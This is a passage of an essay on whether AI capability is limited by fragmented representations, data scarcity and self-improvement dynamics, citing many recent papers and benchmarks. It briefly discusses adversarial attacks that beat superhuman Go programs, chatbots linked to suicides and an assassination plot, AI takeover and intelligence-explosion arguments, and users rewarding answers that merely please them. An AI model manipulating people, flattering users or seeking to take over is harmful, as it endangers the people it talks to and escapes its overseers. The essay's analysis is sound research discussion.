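The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI is not normal technology* cites a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the individual, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-to-one debates. The study was only a partial test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about trained persuaders. Changing someone's opinion in a debate is also easier than getting them to act against their interests.

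*AI is not normal technology* also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged in a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The harm in these cases is serious, but they don't show how much the chatbot contributed or how often a person in its place would have had the same effect, so they can't establish that AI is more persuasive than people.

Chaos in the brain may offer less protection against persuasion than AI Impacts hoped, no matter who is the better persuader. A persuader does not need to forecast what the other person will think ten minutes later, because it can read each reply and adjust, as the pinball player does before each bounce. This works only while the conversation lasts. One commenter on the AI Impacts essay takes some comfort from that, and suggests that a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear an AI's influence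 from someone's mind.

In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many widely predicted harms have not happened, including the use of AI to manipulate elections. They also acknowledge that some effects of chatbots on their users surprised most observers. The election example is evidence about what people have done with AI more than about what AI can do. An AI could be more persuasive than any canvasser in a single conversation and still fail to change an election if few undecided voters talked to it or if both parties used it.

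## Do learning systems hold their knowledge in disconnected pieces?

A system can have all the evidence it needs and still store it badly. Take two programs that add any pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. One holds a table of all 10,000 sums, and the other has a single procedure that adds digits and carries. We can't tell them apart by testing them on those numbers. But if someone asks for 100 + 1, or wants every answer in base nine, the second program needs at most a change to one rule, while the first needs new table entries, thousands of them for base nine.

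Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that neural networks resemble the table more than most researchers assume. Their "fractured entangled representation hypothesis" describes two faults. Knowledge is fractured when several disconnected mechanisms do a job that one could do. It is entangled when features that should vary separately are tied together, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. They call a representation with neither fault unified and factored.

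### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Each internal unit can also be drawn as a picture that shows how active the unit is at each pixel.

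Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 as parents of the next generation. Visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and one line of breeding happened to produce a skull. The researchers then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

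The two networks look very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the first 12 layers show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves match only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network opened the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink, while changing any single weight in the trained network just distorted the picture.

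Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights together in random directions, and the results were still orderly in the bred network and disorderly in the trained one. This addresses the objection that the trained network has tidy features spread across many units, which examining single units or weights would miss.

They suspect that the difference comes from how each network arrived at the skull. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, between the 20th and 36th steps, and later generations built on it. Gradient descent optimized for the skull from the start. Other methods may have the same problem. In an older experiment, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder was given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and it produced more bloated networks than visitors to the site had.

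### Transfer and forgetting

Kumar and colleagues worry that disconnected knowledge could weaken a model's ability to generalise, create and learn. The model may generalise poorly where data are sparse, because a principle it applies elsewhere isn't connected to the new case. This would do the most harm at the frontier of knowledge, where little has been written. Its creative work may also suffer, because inventing a new kind of phone requires knowing which features can change and which belong together. Finally, it may learn inefficiently. If it has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a better method in calculus won't improve its arithmetic in physics.

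A simple function shows how the two faults differ. The graph of y = |x| is a V. A unified network can compute it as

y = k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

where k is 1 and sets the slope of both arms. A fractured network might use a separate number for each arm:

y = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

Suppose we train both networks on the right arm only, until its slope is 0.25. The left arm changes to match in the unified network but keeps its old slope in the fractured one. If the function really is symmetric, the fractured network's left arm should have changed too, but the network hasn't lost anything it had learned. Such a loss requires entanglement, in which many units contribute irregularly to both arms, so training on the right also distorts the left. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, and it is a major obstacle to building systems that keep learning after their initial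 training.

Lehman and Stanley (2026) ran this experiment in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They moved the slope of the right arm from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, in small steps, and measured the error on the left. Their hand-built unified networks forgot much less than conventionally trained ones. In a similar test, they opened and closed the skull's mouth 30 times by training on only part of the picture. The rest of the skull stayed intact in the bred network but decayed in the trained one. Adding spare units to the bred networks made them forget more.

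The benefit depended on what the networks had to learn. When the new pattern was a sawtooth instead of a V, or a cross painted on one side of the skull, the unified networks forgot badly too. Large jumps in slope also caused some forgetting.

A network can also unify its knowledge around the wrong rule. Lehman and Stanley note that between −1 and 1, the V is also part of an endless zigzag. A network that encodes the zigzag is just as unified, but if the true function is a V, it will be wrong outside that interval. Data from inside the interval fit both rules, so unifying the network's knowledge doesn't solve the problem of identifying the right one.

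### From small pictures to language models

The main weakness of the skull experiment is its small scale. Each network learned a single picture, whereas a large language model trains on much of the internet. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that Picbreeder is a toy domain and that more data might fix the problem. A network that had to draw trillions of skulls might encode symmetry once, because one encoding would work for all of them.

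Ordinary training does sometimes lead to this kind of reorganisation. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Within 1,000 steps it got at least 99 per cent of those right but almost none of the others. After about 79,000 steps it solved the others as well, and by then its internal activity formed highly regular patterns. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

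Sheppard and colleagues also found a way to speed it up. They trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first when that activity was hard to compress. With the best version of this penalty, the median run needed 8,000 steps instead of 98,000. The method also produced a more regular network for a Picbreeder butterfly, though not from every random starting point. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always leave knowledge in disconnected pieces, and a change to the training objective may reduce the problem. Nobody knows yet whether the method works for large models.

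Large models have shown both orderly and disorderly behaviour:

| Signs of fragmented knowledge | Signs of unified knowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese | GPT-4 gets such sums right whatever the objects |
| In early 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's | Language models encode counting, days of the week and colours in orderly geometric patterns |
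| GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning | |

The examples in the first two rows, except the geometric patterns, come from Kumar and colleagues, and Sheppard and colleagues cite the rest. The failures fit the hypothesis, but they could have other causes. For example, GPT-4o had surely seen far fewer pictures of ape hands than of human hands, and may have learned too little about ape hands.

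Successes are just as hard to interpret. A newer model that does better at arithmetic may have unified its knowledge, or it may have learned more separate cases in training. Kumar and colleagues make this point themselves, but if failures support their hypothesis and successes don't count against it, no behaviour could refute it. Researchers would have to test it by looking inside the models, and they still lack a good measure of fragmentation there.

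Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may form unified knowledge of the topics their data cover well and fragmented knowledge of the rest. This fits with grokking experiments, in which the number of training steps needed to generalize rises exponentially as the training data shrink. If the suggestion is right, fragmentation results partly from scarce data and would be worst in new science, where an AI could contribute most.

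### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more optimistic view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes how Huh and colleagues measured agreement between image models and language models. They used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. Two unrelated models would agree on about 1 per cent by chance. Huh and colleagues found that agreement with image models was higher for better language models.

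Later work has challenged the result in several ways. *Back into Plato's Cave* repeated the test with a million pictures and found a much weaker trend. A likely reason is that a small collection may contain only ten or so dogs, so two models that both recognise dogs will agree on a dog's neighbours. Among thousands of dogs, they also have to agree on which dogs are most alike.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that similarity scores rise with network size for reasons unrelated to shared knowledge. Deeper networks, for instance, have more layers to compare, so the best-matching pair is more likely to score highly by chance. After the paper corrected for such effects, agreement about the overall arrangement of items mostly disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours survived. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026),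 the models agreed increasingly on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed a real trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

Researchers also disagree about whether representations of text and images can ever converge fully. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend holds for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. However, it also finds that a text model and an image model still agree much less than two models of the same kind. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, trace the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. They also find that systems combining vision and language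 fail less often when the two representations match better, which is some evidence that disconnected knowledge does practical harm.

On the other side, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a theorem that the best representations of texts and images are the same up to a rotation, if the two are views of the same states of the world and training pairs them correctly. It also reports that the representations of a text model with 109 million parameters matched those of image models more closely than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion. So the training method may matter more than scale.

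Even complete convergence would not refute the hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues, because the tests compare which things two models treat as similar, not how many separate mechanisms each model uses. Two tables of sums, for example, would agree perfectly even though each stores every sum separately. Convergence also would not prove that what the models agree on is correct. By Thomas's argument about causes, models trained only to fit observations could agree with one another and still be wrong about what an intervention would do.

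### A shared workspace in a language model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a structure that connects some of a language model's knowledge. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on a theory of the brain. According to that theory, most mental processes run separately and outside awareness, but a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, and people can report it and reason with it.

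The researchers found something similar in Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the workspace as lying in a band of the model's middle layers and holding content that the model can report. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the workspace, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

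This is evidence against a strong version of the fragmentation hypothesis, in which every task has its own disconnected copy of each concept, since one representation of France can evidently serve several purposes. But fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly bypass the workspace. Even when concepts share a workspace, the procedures that use them may not be unified. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study of Claude in which the model added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the total, using several rules of thumb where one procedure would do. Two numbers could pass through a common workspace and still be added by separate rules like these.

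### Could a system trained on human concepts form new ones?

Even a perfectly unified representation might contain only concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind call this worry the "abstraction barrier". A system that learned physics from texts written in 1600 might master the concepts of that time without developing the concept of a field.

Thomas makes the stronger claim that a language model can only be one of a family of functions that its designers fix when they choose its architecture, vocabulary and the length of text it can take in. Training picks one function from that family but cannot add new ones. He compares the model to a pocket calculator, whose designer has determined everything it can compute.

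The comparison understates how large such a family can be. The functions that a big network can represent may well include some that embody concepts nobody has thought of, though training might not find them. Thomas also acknowledges that additions such as an external memory would enlarge the family. He treats these as the work of outside engineers, but a model that can write software could build some of them itself.

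A system can also learn from data other than human writing. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess from its own games, so it wasn't confined to human ideas about chess. Genewein and colleagues think that language models and agents might similarly train on data from their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. That would work best where a good simulator exists.

They also list recent achievements of AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and faster methods for multiplying matrices. These show that training on human work does not confine a system to known results. They are weaker evidence that a system can form new concepts, since a new proof may combine existing ideas. But much human research also combines existing ideas, so a system could advance science a long way before an inability to form new concepts stopped it.

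### Blind spots and uneven reliability

A system whose knowledge is in pieces should sometimes fail on cases that seem no harder than those it handles well. One example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. It won mainly by letting KataGo's stones form a ring and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. Human experts learned to use this method without a computer's help, and it also worked against other top Go programs.

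The failure looks like fragmentation, because a rule about when stones are in danger should apply to a ring as much as to any other shape. But it might also come from a lack of data, since strong players rarely create such rings and KataGo learned by playing against itself. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences, including training on the attack and using a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with other versions of the ring. That makes a simple gap in the data less likely to be the whole explanation, though it doesn't show how KataGo represents groups of stones.

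Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that such failures alone don't prove a lack of general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that no single scale can measure it, and they expect even the most capable AI to make errors that few humans would make. People also have blind spots, such as a tiny working memory, but we are used to those. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

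Measurements of reliability show unevenness across many tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given probability. In 2025 it published these estimates:

| Model | Length at 50 per cent success | Length at 80 per cent success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
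| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

A model's 50 per cent length would exceed its 80 per cent length even if its abilities were not uneven. If it had the same small chance of failing in every minute of every task, the 50 per cent length would be about 3.1 times the 80 per cent length (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fairly close to this. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was much larger, because it completed some tasks that take people many hours and failed at others that take them less than an hour.

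The newer model was therefore more reliable in absolute terms but more uneven. Both estimates are rough. METR put the 50 per cent length for Claude Opus 4.5 between 1 hour 49 minutes and 20 hours 25 minutes, and warned that its tests contained too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. This shortage of long tasks becomes a bigger problem as models improve. The ratio also can't show that a model's knowledge is fragmented, since it would be just as large if the time a task takes people were a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

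## Is a shortage of data holding back today's systems?

If models have fragmented knowledge of the topics their data cover poorly, more data might help. Language models train mostly on text written by people. Developers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 English words each. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To get the best model from a given amount of computing power, developers need about 20 tokens for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network), so a model ten times as large needs ten times as much text.

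The supply of web text is growing much more slowly than the computing power used for pretraining. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3 per cent a year, while pretraining computing power quadruples annually. At those rates, five years would bring 16 per cent more text and about a thousand times as much computing power.

### When does the text run out?

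In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that language models would use up all high-quality text by 2024. They counted about 10 trillion tokens of it, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. In a revised version, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than curated texts, which raised the estimate of the supply fivefold, and that a model can go over the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five.

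The revised estimate starts from about 510 trillion tokens on the part of the web that search engines index. Villalobos and colleagues expect 10 to 40 per cent of this to survive filtering. If we keep a quarter and count repetition as tripling its value, we get

510 trillion × 0.25 × 3 ≈ 380 trillion tokens

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the forecast, publishes a figure of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. On another page, Epoch AI gives a growth rate of 3.7-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to about the start of 2027.

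The date also depends on business decisions. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that text would run out in 2027 if developers used 5 times the recommended amount, and in 2025 if they used 100 times. Their forecast's 80 per cent interval runs from 2026 to 2032. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still relied on this forecast and expected high-quality text to run out later this decade. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical data, mathematical text, high-quality code and languages other than English as already scarce.

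A standard formula shows what would happen next. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If D stops growing, the last term stays fixed, and a larger network can reduce only the middle one. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still make good use of about 100 times more computing power before progress levelled off. At recent growth rates, computing power would increase that much in a little over three years.

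Repeating training text helps only up to a point. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the first four passes over the same text help nearly as much as fresh text, and then the gains fall quickly. In *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026) puts the limit at about two passes for mixture-of-experts models, the type that leading developers now use. These models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, so each sub-network sees a small share of the text and memorises it sooner.

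### How much more could a model learn from the same text?

People need far less text than language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 90 million by the age of 12. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens processes about 8 trillion words, roughly 90,000 times as many.

The ratio overstates the model's disadvantage. The child also sees, touches and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning language. The model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages that the child does not know. But even a much smaller gap would leave a lot of room for better learning methods.

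Kim and colleagues looked for such methods at close to a child's scale, using 200 million tokens and setting no limit on computing power. With standard settings, extra passes over the text or extra parameters eventually made a model worse, because it memorised the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. They found that large models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three small models combined this way did better than the researchers estimated a single model of any size could do.

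Kim and colleagues estimate that, with both changes, a developer could match the standard method using 5.17 times less text. That figure assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, but much of the gain is available in practice. A single model that learned to imitate eight others kept 83 per cent of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, several models trained on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method trained on 73 billion.

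Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a method that hides random words during training, and estimate that it is equivalent to having 30 per cent more text. They also found that the harm from scarce text grows with the size of the model, which the formula above does not allow for because it treats N and D separately. Their work is also a reason for caution about claims of efficient learning. Earlier researchers had reported that diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden words, gain more from repeated text than ordinary language models do, but most of that advantage disappeared when Xu and colleagues gave both types strong weight decay.

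These are useful gains, though small compared with a factor of 90,000. They also come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has shown that they hold at full scale.

### Do data limit intelligence in any learner?

*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, argues that data limits intelligence in both brains and machines. Its evidence comes mainly from human history. People 10,000 years ago had brains capable of far more than they achieved, but nobody had yet discovered what they would have needed to learn. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, and even the cleverest of them did not invent the decimal system, which they eventually learned from Arabic texts. The essay concludes that people copy nearly everything clever they do from others, who found it by trial and error.

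It expects the same of AI. Without new observations, bigger or faster models would bring diminishing returns, as Heylighen also argues. AlphaGo Zero took days to surpass centuries of human experience at Go, but it could play virtually unlimited games against itself. An AI that wanted to take over the world could not practise this way, and would first have to try and conspicuously fail.

The history is good evidence that knowledge accumulates slowly among people, but weaker evidence that all learners get about the same from the same data. The essay attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to a human instinct to imitate, but that instinct is a feature of the learner, and it lets a child learn much more than a chimpanzee would from the same surroundings. Machines might also accumulate knowledge faster than human cultures do, since many copies could try different things and share the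 results. The essay accepts this and considers a group of AIs a much greater threat than a single one.

Timothy Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, thinks the limit is knowledge rather than data. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Another 180 would teach her little that she didn't already know. Lee therefore thinks AI systems that learn better could eliminate the shortage of text, but he expects that they would still level off near human performance on many tasks. To go further, they would need to learn by trial and error in the world, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for the filament of a light bulb.

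Lee adds that knowledge, unlike computing power, is not interchangeable. Knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, and rocket companies keep much of what they know private. He expects many AIs with different strengths, none of them able to take over the world. His example of the student is a good explanation of why more web pages may add little. But the prediction of a plateau near the human level holds only in fields where machines can't easily produce new knowledge for themselves, and each field has to be examined separately.

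Other sceptics measure intelligence by the speed of learning. They point to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which began by imitating human games and then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league. A 35-year-old who had played for 16 hours a day since birth would have about 23 years of practice, so the program needed at least 2,500 times as much. When tactics change, a good player adapts within a few games, while a program with fixed parameters needs more training. The sceptics add that many skills leave few records to train on. Therapists rarely record their sessions, and companies negotiate in private.

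AlphaStar's need for so much experience mattered little in StarCraft, because many simulated games could run at once, but it would matter a great deal in a field where experience arrives slowly. The comparison also covers only learning from scratch. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples, without any change to its parameters, so the amount of data it took to train doesn't tell us how quickly it adapts afterwards.

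### How can developers make new data?

Developers have several ways to get data beyond what people have already written. They differ in where any new information comes from.

| Method | Source of new information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing existing text | None, apart from what the rephrasing model already knows | Cannot teach facts that neither the text nor the model contains |
| Learning from checked answers | A test, such as running a program or verifying a proof | Needs a reliable test and a model that sometimes succeeds |
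| Self-play | The rules of the game | Needs complete rules |
| Simulation | Whatever the simulator gets right | The agent also learns the simulator's mistakes |
| Deployment | The reactions of users and of the outside world | Slow feedback, and users may reward answers that merely please them |

Rephrasing existing text is the cheapest way to make synthetic training data. A small model rewrites a web page in a different style while keeping its facts, so a sentence about California's electricity supply in 2019 might become a question and answer. Tramel cites a 2025 study of more than 1,000 models, which found that mixing one-third rephrased text with two-thirds web text made training five to ten times faster. Models trained only on synthetic text did no better than models trained on ordinary web text. One developer also found that training once on each of ten different rephrasings worked at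 least as well as training ten times on a single rephrasing.

Generating synthetic data takes a modest amount of computing power compared with training. In Tramel's example, generating 1.9 trillion tokens takes about 15 per cent as much computing power as training a model on the full set of 6.3 trillion. He concludes that developers now build leading models with synthetic pretraining. Tramel works on synthetic data at the chip company NVIDIA, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but it does reflect a change since 2024. At that time, Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had proved reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

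Checked answers can take a model beyond its sources. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. If it tries 64 times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96 per cent

A program can find the successful answers, and the developer can train the model to produce more like them. The model will then succeed more often and can move on to harder problems. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, which searched for better moves than its network first suggested and then trained the network to suggest them.

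The method depends on how reliably the check rejects wrong answers. In 100 attempts, this model would produce 5 right answers and 95 wrong ones. A check that accepted one in 20 of the wrong answers would let through about 5 of them, so nearly half of the new training data would be false. Developers can often keep that error rate very low in mathematics and programming, but few people would claim the same for a check on business strategies or political advice.

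Developers can also generate whole tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of artificial worlds that a program generated. Data from real use cover a wider range of subjects. Genewein and colleagues suggest that billions of conversations, together with computing time spent on improving the answers, could supply material just beyond a model's current abilities. Such conversations might also reveal some of the private knowledge that Lee thinks will keep power dispersed. But Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would use private messages at scale, because they would face legal obstacles and competing companies hold the messages.

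### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in *Nature* that training on generated data can ruin a model. They trained each new generation on the previous one's output instead of the earlier data. Over successive generations, the models lost the rare parts of the original data and their output became increasingly uniform, which researchers call model collapse.

Rare material is lost first because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose one word in every thousand in the original text is "heron", and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand words. The chance that "heron" does not appear is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. In that case, a successor trained only on this output would never see the word and so could not pass it on.

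Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that models do not collapse if the real data stay in the mix. A simple case shows how large the difference is. Suppose the first model estimates the average height of adults from 1,000 real measurements. It then invents 1,000 heights around that average, the second model learns from those, and so on. Let s be the first model's expected squared error. If each batch replaces the one before, the errors pile up, and after n generations

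expected squared error = n × s

If every model instead learns from all the batches so far, including the real one,

expected squared error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × s

After 100 generations, the first method has multiplied the error by 100, and the second by only 1.63. The second method's multiplier never exceeds 1.65, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the one before.

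Developers who keep their human text, as most do, can therefore avoid collapse. But the multiplier never falls below 1. The invented heights contain no new measurements, so by the data processing inequality no later model can be expected to beat the first. Rephrased text still helps real language models because they learn inefficiently and miss much of what a page contains.

### Where checking is cheap

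Mathematics is one of the easiest fields to check. FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI, consists of difficult problems whose answers a program can verify, and the hardest, at research level, are in Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

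The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) followed an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections probably explain little of the rise from 5 to nearly 98 per cent. The contribution of generated data is harder to judge, since developers also built larger models and ran them for longer on each problem.

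Other recent achievements also come from tasks where a machine can do much of the checking. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. AI has also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lee's expectation that AI will plateau at the frontier of human knowledge looks wrong for mathematics, because an AI that finds and verifies a new proof has added to that knowledge without needing more human writing to learn from.

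A mathematical problem states its rules, however. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can discover rules by acting. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives these scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026):

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
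|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 per cent |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 per cent |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 per cent |

The September score of 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing models. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The gap suggests that Astra's lower score was due more to lacking a good way to keep track of what had happened than to being unable to work out the rules.

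These results count against the view that AI systems have only the skills fixed during their training. A model that succeeds at an unfamiliar game has learned something during the game, from far less experience than AlphaStar needed. But the games are small and give immediate feedback, and a wrong move has almost no consequences. Developers can also write any number of similar games for a model to practise on beforehand, so a high score doesn't prove that the model would learn as quickly in a setting unlike anything in its training.

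### Where each observation is expensive

The simulator that Straka and colleagues used for Generals.io processes over 40 million frames a second. A robot whose camera takes 30 frames a second would need about 15 days to record that many. A thousand robots could do it in 22 minutes, but people would have to buy and repair them and reset their surroundings.

Robots can't make up for this just by reading or watching. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the video on the web is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens of text, more than twice the text on the indexed web. But a video of someone tightening a screw doesn't record how hard they press. A simulator can supply the missing forces if it models friction and soft materials well enough for the skill to work on a real screw.

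In laboratory biology, an AI can propose experiments much faster than anyone can carry them out. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which AI agents hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. The agents can rank thousands of ideas in a day, but finding out whether a drug works still requires testing it in cells, animals and patients, and those tests can go no faster than the biological response.

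AI has succeeded in biology where people had already collected the data. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. A more recent case is less clear. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited its model, Claude, with part of a discovery (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). *The New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). Even if Claude's contribution was important, it built on observations that took people years to collect.

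Genewein and colleagues think the shortage of data will probably slow AI but not stop it, if developers can increase generated data as fast as computing power. Developers can already do this in much of mathematics and programming, but not in robotics or most of biology. A system trained on proofs might reason well enough to need fewer experiments, and Villalobos and colleagues list transfer from data-rich fields as one way progress could continue. To test this, researchers would have to compare how many experiments a model and a good biologist each need to settle a new biological question. Neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI-3 measures this.

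## Could a system improve itself past these limits?

People designed most of the learning methods and data sources described so far. Good expected a machine to take over that work and do it better. If one does, today's wasteful use of data might be temporary. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved AI then does so better or faster.

Repeated self-improvement could not remove every limit. A system still could not learn from a survey alone how people who never responded would have answered, and it could not exceed AIXI's expected reward under AIXI's own prior. But most systems fall well short of what their evidence allows, and self-improvement might close that gap. How quickly it could do so depends on whether each improvement makes the next one harder.

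### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom summed up the dynamics in one line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether from human researchers or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. As Benthall points out, Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities, so the equation can't produce a forecast, but it can show what the idea of an explosion depends on.

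Suppose a system starts with intelligence I = 1, gets no outside help, and puts in effort equal to I. The result then depends on how recalcitrance changes as I grows:

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Intelligence after five time units |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | I | 148 |
| Rises with the square root of I | √I | 12 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 1 | 6 |
| Falls in proportion to I | I² | Infinite after one time unit |

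If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and this case is what makes Bostrom's argument persuasive. Benthall replies that recalcitrance may rise, because a system might find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, so Benthall sees no explosion and much less risk of catastrophe.

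Linear growth can still be fast, because its speed depends on the constants, which the table sets to 1 for convenience. At 100 units of improvement a year, the system would go from 1 to 101 in the first year. Whether growth is linear also depends on the assumption about effort. A system that became twice as intelligent might also earn enough to run twice as many copies of itself, and so put in four times the effort. Growth would then be exponential again, even if recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence.

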